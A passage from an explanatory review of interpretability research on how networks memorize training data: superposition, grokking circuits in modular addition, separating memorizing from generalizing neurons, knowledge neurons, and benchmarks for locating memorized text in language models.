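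The networks that had memorized shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than those trained on true labels, although a higher fraction of shuffled labels didn't always mean a faster loss. Adding random noise to all the neurons at once had the same effect in the two smaller networks. The memorizing networks were therefore sensitive to disturbances in arbitrary directions as well as to the loss of particular neurons.

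Morcos and colleagues reasoned that a network has to use more of its capacity to memorize arbitrary labels than to learn a rule, so a random removal is more likely to hit something it needs. This is nearly the opposite of five dedicated neurons holding each label. Memorizing networks tolerate random removal badly, which fits better with many neurons each contributing a little to a thin margin. If a wrong label depended on five neurons alone and survived until all of them were gone, zeroing a random half of the network would erase only about 3% of such labels (0.5<sup>5</sup>), and memorizing networks should tolerate random removal well. The comparison is loose, because Morcos and colleagues compared whole networks, whereas Maini and colleagues compared images within one network.

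The link between sensitivity and memorization also appeared in networks trained without shuffled labels. Among 200 networks of the same design trained on ordinary CIFAR-10, the five that generalized best withstood random removal better than the five that generalized worst.

Training may also affect how many neurons a memory depends on. Morcos and colleagues trained networks on shuffled MNIST labels using dropout, which switches off a random fraction of neurons at every training step. They tried fractions of 10%, 20% and 30%. The networks withstood the removal of neurons up to roughly the fraction used in training, and then their accuracy fell sharply. The researchers suggest that such a network copies what it has memorized into just enough extra directions to survive the dropout. A neuron count from one network may therefore not apply to another trained differently on the same data.

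They also checked whether neurons that respond selectively to one class matter more to the network. Their selectivity score has the same form as UnitMem, but uses classes instead of single images. On MNIST, selectivity barely correlated with how much removing the neuron harmed the network (0.095), and on CIFAR-10 the correlation was negative (−0.428), mostly because of the early layers. A neuron's selectivity for one class is therefore poor evidence that the network relies on it, and the same may be true of neurons that respond selectively to a single image.

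### One neuron, many memories

A typical ResNet-9 has too few neurons for each wrong label to have its own set. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 10% label noise gives about 5,000 wrong labels. At 5.1 neurons each, separate sets would require about 25,000 neurons, but the network has at most a few thousand channels. The average channel must therefore be critical for several memorized images, and probably for clean ones too. Neurons are also shared in image generators. In *Finding NeMo* (2024), switching off a pair of neurons disrupted the memorized template common to several different prompts for iPhone cases.

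Networks also don't learn arbitrary labels independently of each other. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained small convolutional networks on random labels and counted how often each image had to appear before the network got 95% of the labels right. The count fell as the training set grew, following *a* + *b*/*n* for *n* images. If the network worked like a lookup table, the count should stay the same however many unrelated images were added. With a fixed batch size and learning rate, their fitted values imply about 59 appearances per image for 3,125 images and about 36 for the full 50,000.

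A larger dataset gives more weight updates per pass, which could explain part of this. But the count also fell when Attri and Guth scaled the batch size to keep the number of updates roughly constant. With random pixels in place of photographs, the benefit remained only under the fixed settings. They did not identify the mechanism. They measured how fast networks memorize, so their result is only indirect evidence that the stored labels share neurons.

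In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) use a toy model to show how that sharing could work. They point out that giving each memorized text its own neuron would be very wasteful, since each neuron would almost always be inactive. A network could instead use superposition, which means representing more things than it has neurons by giving each thing a direction that overlaps with the others. The overlap causes confusion when several things occur at once, but two memorized texts never do.

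Their network takes in 10,000 numbers, called features, nearly all of them zero in any one example. It squeezes them into two hidden neurons and then tries to reconstruct the input:

*h* = *Wx*, *x*′ = ReLU(*W*<sup>T</sup>*h* + *b*)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Together with the constants *b*, this can suppress faint traces of the wrong example. The researchers trained the network on sets of different sizes and plotted the two hidden values.

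With few training examples, each example became one corner of a regular polygon. The researchers measured the share of the hidden space that an example takes up as its dimensionality,

*D*<sub>i</sub> = ‖*h*<sub>i</sub>‖² / Σ<sub>j</sub> (*ĥ*<sub>i</sub> · *h*<sub>j</sub>)²

where *ĥ*<sub>i</sub> is *h*<sub>i</sub> scaled to length 1. For *T* examples in a regular polygon this equals 2/*T*, so ten memorized examples take up a fifth of a dimension each. With many examples, the network instead represented five of the 10,000 features as a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. Those features helped with new inputs too. Between the two regimes, error on new inputs rose and then fell again as the training set grew, a pattern called double descent.

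In the memorizing regime, both hidden neurons take part in nearly every memory, so zeroing either one would distort almost all of them. Each example has its own direction in the hidden space, so an edit to remove a single memory would have to target that direction. The neurons have no special status, because rotating the polygon leaves the network's output unchanged.

The toy model is very different from an image classifier. It reconstructs its input instead of assigning labels, and the researchers chose data to make the effect as clear as possible. Two replications found the same basic pattern. Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, found the same regimes, although general features appeared at 20,000 examples instead of 5,000. Marius Hobbhahn of the University of Tübingen also found them, using a tenth as many features.

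The switch between regimes is less clean than it first looked. Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan revisited it in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), an informal report from the company where the original work was done. They attributed the messy results at intermediate dataset sizes to training that had failed to find the best solution. With better training, memorizing fitted the data best up to about 500,000 examples. Above roughly 1,000, the network no longer memorized examples individually and began to store clusters of examples with shared features, which are partly memories and partly general patterns.

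Jermyn also repeated one example five times in a training set of 30,000, large enough for the network to learn general features. The network represented four general features and the repeated example, which replaced the fifth feature. So the same two neurons can store both a memorized example and general features.

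## Memorizing and generalizing circuits in networks trained on arithmetic

Memorizing is easier to tell from generalizing in networks trained on arithmetic than in image classifiers, partly because arithmetic has exact rules, while nobody can write down the rule for recognising a dog. Researchers can generate every possible arithmetic question, test a network on the ones it has never seen and, if the network is small, work out how it computes the answer. Some of these networks use different neurons to memorize and to generalize, while others memorize by adjusting the same neurons that compute the right answer.

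### Grokking

Most of this work uses modular addition, which resembles adding hours on a clock. Given two whole numbers *a* and *b* between 0 and *P* − 1, the network has to output the remainder when *a* + *b* is divided by *P*. If *P* = 113, the answer for 70 and 60 is 17, because 130 − 113 = 17. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, so a researcher can train the network on some of them and test it on all the others.

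Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported in *Grokking* that small networks trained on arithmetic tasks can generalize long after they have fitted their training examples. Until then, they may do no better than chance on new questions. The researchers called this delayed generalization grokking, and found that networks with less training data needed more training before it happened.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons on 30% of the pairs for *P* = 113, or about 3,800 questions. It soon answered all of these correctly, but its accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed low for thousands of epochs, then rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000. The network had first memorized its training pairs and later learned to add.

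Their training included weight decay, a penalty that constantly pushes the weights towards zero. Without it, or some other form of regularization (a restraint on how complicated a solution the network can learn), the networks did not grok.

### How the network adds

Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm that the finished network uses. They call the parts that carry it out a circuit, meaning a set of connected components that together compute one behaviour. The circuit places numbers around a circle and adds them as angles:

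1. It turns *a* and *b* into the sines and cosines of the angles *w*<sub>k</sub>*a* and *w*<sub>k</sub>*b*, where *w*<sub>k</sub> = 2π*k*/*P*. The frequency *k* is the number of times that counting from 0 to *P* goes round the circle.
2. The attention and feed-forward layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using identities such as cos(*w*<sub>k</sub>(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*w*<sub>k</sub>*a*) cos(*w*<sub>k</sub>*b*) − sin(*w*<sub>k</sub>*a*) sin(*w*<sub>k</sub>*b*).
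3. For every possible answer *c*, the output weights compute cos(*w*<sub>k</sub>(*a* + *b* − *c*)) and add up the results for several frequencies. The total is the logit of *c*.

For 70 + 60 with *k* = 1, each unit is 360/113 ≈ 3.19 degrees, so 70 is at 223.0° and 60 is at 191.2°. These angles add up to 414.2°, which is one full turn plus 54.2°, the position of 17. A full turn is 113 units, so wrapping around the circle removes the extra 113. The network has only the sines and cosines, so it uses step 2 to compute the cosine of 54.2°: (−0.731 × −0.981) − (−0.682 × −0.193) = 0.585.

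The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If each counts equally, three of the 113 possible answers to 70 + 60 score as follows:

| Answer | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

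With frequency 14 alone, 25 would score almost as high as 17. Only the correct answer gets the full score at every frequency.

To check that the network relies on this algorithm, the researchers deleted parts of its output. Removing any one of the five frequencies made its predictions much worse. Removing everything except the five cut the loss (the measure of error that training minimizes) by 70%. So by the end of training, whatever the network still computed outside the circuit made its predictions slightly worse.

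### Separating the two parts during training

Nanda and colleagues then made the same deletions in earlier versions of the network, which gave them two measures of how far each solution had developed.

Restricted loss is the loss after deleting everything except the key frequencies. It is low when the generalizing circuit works well on its own. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the key frequencies. The researchers expected this deletion to leave a memorizing solution mostly intact, because memorizing the pairs does not require those five particular frequencies. Excluded loss should then be low while the network relies on memorization and high once it relies on the circuit.

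Together, the measures divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

Training and test loss showed no visible change for 8,000 epochs while the network gradually moved from using memorized answers to using the circuit. Test loss probably stayed high because the remaining memorization still distorted answers to new questions, and dropped when weight decay removed that memorization. If so, the sudden improvement came largely from losing memorized content after the network had already learned to add.

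These measures are limited as evidence of where memorized content is stored. Computing them requires the key frequencies, which researchers find by analysing the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that progress measures typically work backwards from the end of training. Nanda and colleagues also identified the memorizing part only as what remains when the circuit's frequencies are removed, and they did not establish how it works or which neurons held it. In the finished network, 433 of the 512 neurons mostly followed a single frequency, so the circuit had come to occupy most of the layer. Some of those neurons had probably helped to store memorized pairs earlier.

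### Why the network gives up its memorized answers

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, asked why training would replace a solution that already answers every training question correctly. Their explanation depends on weight decay. The network minimizes

*L* = *L*<sub>prediction</sub> + (α/2) ‖θ‖²

where θ stands for all the weights, ‖θ‖ is their norm (the square root of the sum of their squares), and α sets the strength of the penalty. Larger weights produce larger logits and so more confident answers, which lowers the first term but raises the second. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with a small norm. When two circuits give the same correct answers, weight decay favours the more efficient one.

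A memorizing circuit has to store something extra for each new training pair, so the norm it needs should grow with the dataset. A circuit that adds already handles new pairs, so its norm should stay the same. Some invented numbers show what follows. Suppose that, to reach a certain confidence, memorization costs 1 unit of squared weight per pair and the adding circuit costs 1,000 units in total:

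| Training pairs | Cost of memorizing | Cost of adding | Cheaper solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | 1,000 | Memorizing |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Neither |
| 3,800 | 3,800 | 1,000 | Adding |

With 3,800 pairs, switching from memorizing to adding leaves every training answer unchanged and cuts the penalty by almost three-quarters. With 400 pairs, the network should keep memorizing however long it trains. The critical dataset size is the size at which the two penalties are equal, here 1,000 pairs. The actual penalty for memorizing need not grow linearly with dataset size, since the argument requires only that it grows.

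This explains why the network ends up adding, but not why it memorizes first. To explain that, Varma and colleagues assume that the adding circuit is slower to learn. They built a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one right on all questions and one right only on the training questions, and let training adjust how strongly each contributed. The general table had a norm of 1 and the memorizing table a norm of 2, and the general one started out learning much more slowly. The test loss fell late, as in grokking. When they raised the general table's norm to 4, the test loss never fell, and when both tables learned at the same speed, there was no delay. The simulation shows that these conditions are enough to produce grokking, but the researchers set them by hand.

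The evidence from real networks is stronger. Researchers trained one-layer transformers on random labels, which leave no rule to learn, to measure memorization alone. To measure adding alone, they trained on large datasets and checked that the output came almost entirely from the trigonometric circuit. The memorizing networks needed a larger norm to produce the same logit as the dataset grew, and the adding networks did not. But results varied a lot between random starting points, and some memorizing networks needed a smaller norm for the same logit than some adding ones.

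### Reverting to memorization

If efficiency determines which circuit a network uses, a network that has learned to add should go back to memorizing when its training set shrinks below the critical size. Varma and colleagues tested this by training networks on all the pairs until they generalized perfectly, then continuing to train them on a small subset of those pairs. The networks already answered every pair in the subset correctly, but when the subset was small enough, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed perfect. They called this ungrokking.

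The theory also implies that the strength of weight decay shouldn't affect the critical size, because the penalty applies to both circuits. In the experiment, accuracy dropped at almost the same subset size across a range of strengths, and the same held for most of the other tasks tested. Few people would have predicted this without the theory, so the result is good evidence for it.

Near the critical dataset size, the memorizing and generalizing circuits should be about equally efficient. Varma and colleagues reasoned that a network would end up with either one circuit or a mixture of both, and that a mixture should give middling test accuracy. They trained 10 networks at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least 6 of the 200 runs ended with middling test accuracy, which they called semi-grokking. In one example, test accuracy settled at 83%. This supports the theory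 less strongly, because the theory allowed for either outcome.

The critical size also depended on the network's history. Ungrokking networks reached about 70% test accuracy with 800 to 1,000 pairs, while a network trained from scratch needed around 2,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification, because the starting point affects which circuits training finds.

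They consider the reliance on weight decay the biggest limitation of their account, since other researchers have seen grokking without it. They suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar bias. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) attributes most of the apparent gap in grokking speed between transformers and simpler networks to differences in optimizer and regularization. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) cites a similar result by Manir and Rupa, who found that architecture matters less than regularization and optimization.

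Varma and colleagues did not understand the memorizing algorithm either, which is the more serious gap for localization. Like Nanda and colleagues, they measured its contribution as the part of the output that the trigonometric circuit does not explain. They warn that this probably attributes some of the memorization to the circuit, since both favour the same answers on the training pairs.

### A few neurons take over

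Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, looked for the memorizing and generalizing solutions in a network's neurons. They used a sparse parity task, in which the input is a string of 40 values, each 1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of three of them. The network has to learn which three. They trained a network with one layer of 1,000 neurons on 1,000 examples, and it grokked.

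At each point in training, the researchers removed neurons, starting with those that had the smallest incoming weights, and found the smallest set that still gave the same predictions as the whole network. Before the network generalized, this set was large. Afterwards it had only 6 or 8 neurons in each of five runs. Eight neurons can compute the rule, with one for each of the 2 × 2 × 2 combinations of the three values, and the researchers also constructed a solution with six. They suspect that the networks learned similar solutions.

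Shortly before the change, the weights of some neurons began to grow rapidly, while those of most of the rest shrank towards zero. Until then, both groups had weights of about the same average size. After the change, the rest reproduced the whole network's predictions less well than before.

This result is closer to showing a separate location for generalization than anything in the image experiments. It gives much less information about where memorized examples are stored, because "the rest of the network" is not very specific. Merrill and colleagues also doubt that the early network only memorizes. In a separate experiment on modular addition, test accuracy before grokking was above chance, at about the level expected of a network that had memorized the answer to *a* + *b* and also used it for *b* + *a*. The early network had apparently learned that order doesn't matter.

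### Networks that have to keep both

Except for those that Varma and colleagues trained on random labels, the networks in these experiments were trained on correct labels, so a network that learned the rule had nothing left to memorize. Researchers add label noise to study how a network stores exceptions alongside a rule.

In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons on half the pairs for *P* = 97, after replacing 35% of the labels with random ones. Without weight decay, the network learned almost all the training labels, including the wrong ones, and also gave the correct answer for nearly all the pairs it had not seen in training.

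To tell the neurons apart, the researchers measured how regular each neuron's weights were. A neuron that serves the adding rule should have weights that rise and fall as a single wave. They split each set of weights into waves of different frequencies and calculated

IPR = Σ<sub>i</sub> |*ũ*<sub>i</sub>|⁴ / (Σ<sub>i</sub> |*ũ*<sub>i</sub>|²)²

where *ũ*<sub>i</sub> is the strength of wave *i*. This number, the inverse participation ratio, is 1 if a single wave accounts for everything and 1/*P* if all the waves are equally strong. The neurons fell into two groups, one with high values and one with low values.

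Doshi and colleagues then removed neurons one at a time, starting from either the lowest or the highest values. When they started from the lowest, the network stopped producing the wrong labels it had memorized, and its accuracy stayed high on new questions and correctly labelled training questions. When they started from the highest, it could no longer answer new questions but still produced the wrong labels. Either result alone could mean that one skill is more fragile than the other, but together they rule this out, because each skill survived the removal that destroyed the other. Maini and colleagues could not rule it out for their image classifier.

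The network stored the wrong labels separately from the rule, but it had too few neurons to store each wrong label in its own neuron. With 35% noise, half of the 9,409 pairs included about 1,650 wrong labels, more than three for every neuron in the network, and only some of the neurons stored them. Removing the low-IPR neurons deletes the wrong labels together, and the experiment did not test whether a researcher could delete one and keep the rest.

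Moderate weight decay made the network ignore some of the wrong labels, and stronger weight decay made it ignore them all. It then scored 100% on new questions but only about 65% on its training set, because it gave the true answers even to the questions with wrong labels. Generalizing neurons had replaced almost all the memorizing ones. Dropout had a similar effect. The researchers suggest that several neurons can share one frequency, so the rule survives when some of them are switched off, whereas memorized labels have no such backup. Morcos and colleagues similarly found that networks trained on shuffled labels cope badly with the loss of random neurons. Batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's output, left the memorizing neurons in place but reduced their output.

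Doshi and colleagues chose a network in which this separation is easy to find. Its neurons square their input, and with that activation function a set of pure waves solves modular addition almost exactly. In one-layer transformers and deeper networks with ReLU neurons, weight decay also pushed neurons towards regular waves, but dropout and batch normalization did not make these networks ignore the wrong labels completely, as they had in the first network.

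Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, found less separation between memorization and generalization in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They used *P* = 113 and made up to 80% of the training labels wrong. Even at 80%, the rule is still learnable, because the correct answer is the label in 20% of cases, while each wrong answer is the label in only 0.7% (80% shared among 112 answers). But the network also has to output the wrong labels it has memorized, which obscures what it has learned about the rule.

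Researchers recovered the rule by splitting each neuron's weights between two networks. The first kept only the strongest wave in the neuron's outgoing weights and the matching wave in its incoming weights, and the second kept the rest. The first network answered nearly all the new questions correctly, even when the original had been trained with 80% label noise. The second kept most of the wrong labels and did poorly on new questions.

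The rule and the exceptions could therefore be separated, but individual neurons held parts of both. When Liu and Lu tried to sort whole neurons into a generalizing and a memorizing group, using a method that did not rely on knowing the task, accuracy on new questions improved less than it did with filtering. They describe the two as deeply entangled at the level of neurons. Their study differs from that of Doshi and colleagues in activation function, loss and amount of noise, so it isn't clear why Doshi and colleagues found much cleaner groups. Both studies separated the parts best by using the known solution to modular addition, and nobody has such a solution for recognising dogs or writing English.

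### Memorizing on top of a calculation

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, found an even closer relationship between the two skills in small language models. They trained transformers from scratch on two tasks:

- In four-digit addition, the model completes sums such as 3012 + 2473 = 5485. It trained on 40,000 sums, and 5% of them had a wrong answer that differed from the true one in every digit.
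- In two-hop reasoning, the model answers questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" It has to work out that Adam's mentor is Drew and then that Drew has a crush on Helen. Again, some of the training answers were wrong.

Both models eventually reproduced the wrong answers and answered new questions correctly, but they generalized before they memorized, the reverse of grokking. By step 4,000, the addition model gave the true answer to nearly all the sums with wrong labels, although it had never seen those true answers. After step 5,000, it began to switch to the wrong labels. Du and colleagues do not claim that this order is universal, and Liu and Lu's networks learned wrong labels slightly faster than correct ones from the start.

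The addition model still calculated the true answer after it had memorized the wrong one. The researchers decoded the residual stream after each layer as if it were the final output, a method called the logit lens. For sums with a memorized wrong answer, decoding after the third of the four layers gave the correct first digit about 50% of the time and the memorized one about 10% of the time. After the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. When given the correct first digit, the model completed the rest of the true answer almost perfectly.

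In the two-hop task, a model that has memorized an answer to the question about Adam can give it without identifying his mentor. Du and colleagues tested whether the model still depends on this step. One layer at a time, they trained simple classifiers to detect the mentor in the residual stream, removed the directions the classifiers used, and ran the rest of the model. The probability of the memorized wrong answer dropped substantially, especially at the third layer, but the probability of correct answers to new questions dropped more.

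Switching off important attention heads in this model also harmed new answers more than memorized ones. In the addition model, correct sums depended most on the heads that read the first digit of each number, while memorized answers depended about equally on the heads that read the first digits and those that read the second. Du and colleagues take this to mean that the model gathers a memorized wrong answer from many parts of the input instead of looking it up with a single key.

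Du and colleagues compared neurons in the final addition model with those in a version from step 1,000, before it learned the wrong labels. One neuron in the early version responded strongly when the sum was between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000. For 3536 + 4028, whose true answer is 7564, its activation fell from 2.07 to 0.18 after the model memorized 6108 instead. On other sums the neuron behaved much as before, with some added noise. Du and colleagues call this an outlier heuristic, since the neuron keeps its general pattern except on one input.

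They then tested this on whole layers by replacing the neurons' activations in the final model with those from the early version. In the higher layers, this sharply reduced the model's recall of wrong labels and hardly affected its answers to new questions. So the change that stores the exceptions may be removable even when the same neurons serve both skills. But this method required a copy of the model from before it memorized anything, which a developer trying to delete a phone number will rarely have.

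The researchers also used an approximate form of activation patching to trace the circuits that produce memorized answers and those that answer new questions. The circuits overlapped heavily, and the memorizing circuit often contained the generalizing one. The overlap alone is weak evidence that one depends on the other, since any two circuits that read the same digits in the same format will share components. Removing the mentor from the residual stream is a better test because it disrupts a step that only reasoning should need.

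### Larger models

There is little evidence that these findings hold at a larger scale. Du and colleagues repeated the logit-lens test on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion weights, and again saw the correct answer in earlier layers and the memorized one in later layers. However, they had reset its weights and trained it only on addition, so the result extends to a larger network but not to one that has learned language. They note that an earlier study of pretrained language models also found that verbatim recall builds on general ability.

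Liu and Lu report that their filtering method also works on a transformer. In their networks with one hidden layer, once a network was large enough to memorize all the wrong labels, making it wider either improved its accuracy on new questions or left it unchanged.

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that grokking by itself shows a network has replaced memorization with a rule. In transformers that reuse the same weights at every layer, some training runs generalized late and suddenly without forming the expected circuit, which the paper calls fake grokking. It also found that the circuits transferred poorly to new facts. The study could not search widely for the conditions that cause fake grokking because a single run often takes more than a million steps. The paper also cautions that its results may not apply to ordinary transformers, which have separate weights for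 each layer.

Varma and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect less clear results in language models. Their account of grokking requires two distinct groups of circuits, one efficient but slow to learn, the other inefficient but quick to learn, with nothing in between. A model that learns spelling, grammar and arithmetic together will have many circuits with a wide range of speeds and efficiencies, so the boundary between memorizing and generalizing may not be sharp.

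## Testing methods that search for the neurons behind a memorized text

Unlike with modular addition, researchers have no known calculation to look for when a language model recites a software licence. They score each neuron for its part in producing the passage and treat the highest-scoring neurons as the passage's location. Different scoring methods select different neurons, so researchers need a way to check the results.

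Many of these searches cover only the feed-forward blocks, because of earlier research on how language models recall facts.

### Feed-forward blocks as key-value memories

Feed-forward blocks hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that their formula closely resembles that of a key-value memory, which compares a query with a list of keys and returns a mixture of the values attached to the matching ones. Leaving out constants, the block's output is

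FF(*r*) = Σ<sub>i</sub> *h*<sub>i</sub> *v*<sub>i</sub>, with *h*<sub>i</sub> = σ(*k*<sub>i</sub> · *r*)

where *r* is the residual stream. Neuron *i*'s row of *W*<sub>in</sub> is the key *k*<sub>i</sub>, its column of *W*<sub>out</sub> is the value *v*<sub>i</sub>, and its activation *h*<sub>i</sub> sets how much of the value the block adds.

To find out what the keys match, the researchers took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and sampled 160 of its 65,536 neurons. For each neuron, they found the 25 sentence openings in the training data that activated it most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. Neurons in the lower layers mostly responded to wording, such as text ending in "substitutes", while those in the upper layers responded more to topics, such as television shows.

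Geva and colleagues then converted each value into a ranking of possible next words. For up to 3.5% of neurons in the upper layers, the top-ranked word was the one that followed the text that most activated the neuron. That share is small but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

These findings do not mean that each neuron stores one particular text. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every neuron in it. When a single neuron agreed with its layer, the predicted word was often a common one like "the", or the input was only a few tokens long. Geva and colleagues suggested that individual neurons may store very common patterns. Researchers still use the key-value view, for example in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*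 (2025).

### Neurons for facts

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched for the neurons behind particular facts. They gave the language model BERT sentences with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and scored each feed-forward neuron by integrated gradients:

*A*(*i*) = *h*<sub>i</sub> ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> ∂*P*(α*h*<sub>i</sub>)/∂*h*<sub>i</sub> dα

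Here *P*(α*h*<sub>i</sub>) is the probability of the right answer when the neuron's activation is scaled to a fraction α of its normal value. An ordinary gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, which may be near zero if the model already gives its answer a probability close to 1. Integrated gradients add up the effects along the whole path from zero to the normal activation.

To discard neurons that respond to wording, Dai and colleagues kept the high-scoring neurons that recurred across differently worded prompts for the same fact. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, but they had adjusted the cut-off for each type of fact until the average fell between two and five, so the figure partly reflects their settings.

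Zeroing these neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Zeroing neurons chosen only for their high activation lowered it by about 1.5%. The selected neurons matter more than others, but most of the probability remained without them. The researchers also tried to replace one answer with another by changing the neurons' values. The new answer became the top prediction in 34.4% of cases, and in none when they made the same change to random neurons.

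Later researchers have treated knowledge neurons as an established sign of recall. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) uses their activity to measure whether a model retrieves the facts it needs while reasoning and extends the method to multi-token answers.

### Successful edits at the wrong location

Many researchers, including Dai and colleagues, have supported a claim about where a fact is stored by editing that location and showing that the model's answer changes. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, 2023) tested whether edits work better where a fact appears to be stored.

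They located facts by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. In one example, the language model GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the city of the Space Needle. Adding random noise to the words "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original activations at a few neighbouring layers and measure how much of the probability returns:

tracing effect = (*P*<sub>restored</sub> − *P*<sub>noised</sub>) / (*P*<sub>original</sub> − *P*<sub>noised</sub>)

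If restoring the layers brought the probability back to 0.462, the effect would be 0.5. A high value means the activations in those layers carry the fact.

Hase and colleagues used causal tracing to estimate how much each layer contributes to GPT-J's recall of 652 facts. They then used the editing method ROME to replace each fact with a false one by changing the output weights of a single feed-forward layer. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, edits worked slightly worse on facts with a larger tracing effect (a correlation of −0.13). In most other layers there was almost no relationship. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

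Deleting a memorized text is more like erasing a fact than replacing it, so the researchers also tested erasure, along with three other variants and three more editing methods. Knowing the tracing effect improved predictions of editing success by at most about three percentage points.

Hase and colleagues propose that information builds up in the residual stream layer by layer, and an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. Many layers could hold a fact, although only some do. If this is right, a successful edit to a layer doesn't show that the model originally stored the fact there. This does not make causal tracing wrong, since tracing measures which activations carry information, while editing tests where a change to the weights can alter the answer. Hase and colleagues tested two models on short English factual statements and caution that other kinds of knowledge may behave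 differently.

### Neurons for people and places

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for one neuron per person, place or other named thing, instead of a few neurons per fact as in earlier work. They put 200 popular names into prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and ranked every neuron by how strongly and consistently it responded to each name. In Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights, 99% of the top-ranked neurons were in the first six layers.

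Next, they multiplied each neuron's activation by a negative number. Multiplying the Obama neuron's activation by −3 lowered a normalized score for recall of facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 showed such a selective effect. Flipping a neuron's sign is harsher than switching it off, because the neuron then adds the opposite of its usual output. The test therefore shows that a neuron can disrupt recall, but not that recall needs it.

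The researchers also replaced the name in a question with "X" and set the activation of the neuron matched to that name by hand. On questions the model could normally answer, one of its top five next tokens began the right answer in 63.3% of cases, compared with 1.8% when they used another name's neuron. They chose the activation strength separately for each name, which they acknowledge may inflate the result.

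Yona and colleagues describe these neurons as access points to facts held elsewhere. Some names have the same top neuron, such as Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, or Japan and the Empire of Japan. The effects were much weaker in other model families. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, 40 neurons each passed the first test, and only 5 of those passed the second.

### Planting a sentence and removing a passage

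When Dai and colleagues searched for the neurons behind a fact, they could filter out those that respond to wording, because people can express a fact in many ways. The same filter would not suit a memorized passage, which is one long string whose wording is what the model has memorized.

*Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) introduces two benchmarks for methods that locate memorized text. INJ (injection) plants a new sentence in neurons that the researchers have chosen, then checks whether a method finds those neurons. DEL (deletion) uses passages that the model memorized during ordinary training. The researchers zero the neurons that a method selects and measure what the model forgets. DEL answers part of the objection from Hase and colleagues, because zeroing a neuron can only remove its contribution, whereas gradient descent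 can overwrite an answer by changing almost any part of the model.

They compared five methods on GPT-2 models and two sizes of Pythia. Each method gives every neuron a score *A*(*i*) for a given passage and selects the top *k*% of neurons in each layer. Most of the scores use the memorization loss, which measures how improbable the model finds the *T* tokens of the suffix:

ℓ = −(1/*T*) Σ<sub>t</sub> log *P*(*s*<sub>t</sub> | all earlier tokens)

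- **Zero-out** removes one neuron at a time and records how much the loss rises: *A*(*i*) = ℓ<sub>without *i*</sub> − ℓ.
- **Activations** multiplies the size of the neuron's activation by the length of its value vector and averages over the suffix: *A*(*i*) = (1/*T*) Σ<sub>t</sub> |*h*<sub>i,t</sub>| ‖*v*<sub>i</sub>‖.
- **Integrated gradients** applies the formula of Dai and colleagues at each suffix token, scaling all the neurons in a layer together, and averages the results. Other researchers have used the same approach to look for "privacy neurons" that hold personal data.
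- **Slimming** multiplies each activation by a mask value *m*<sub>i</sub> between 0 and 1 and trains only the masks, minimizing ℓ + λ Σ<sub>i</sub> |*m*<sub>i</sub>|. The penalty pushes masks towards zero unless the passage needs the neuron, and the score is the final *m*<sub>i</sub>.
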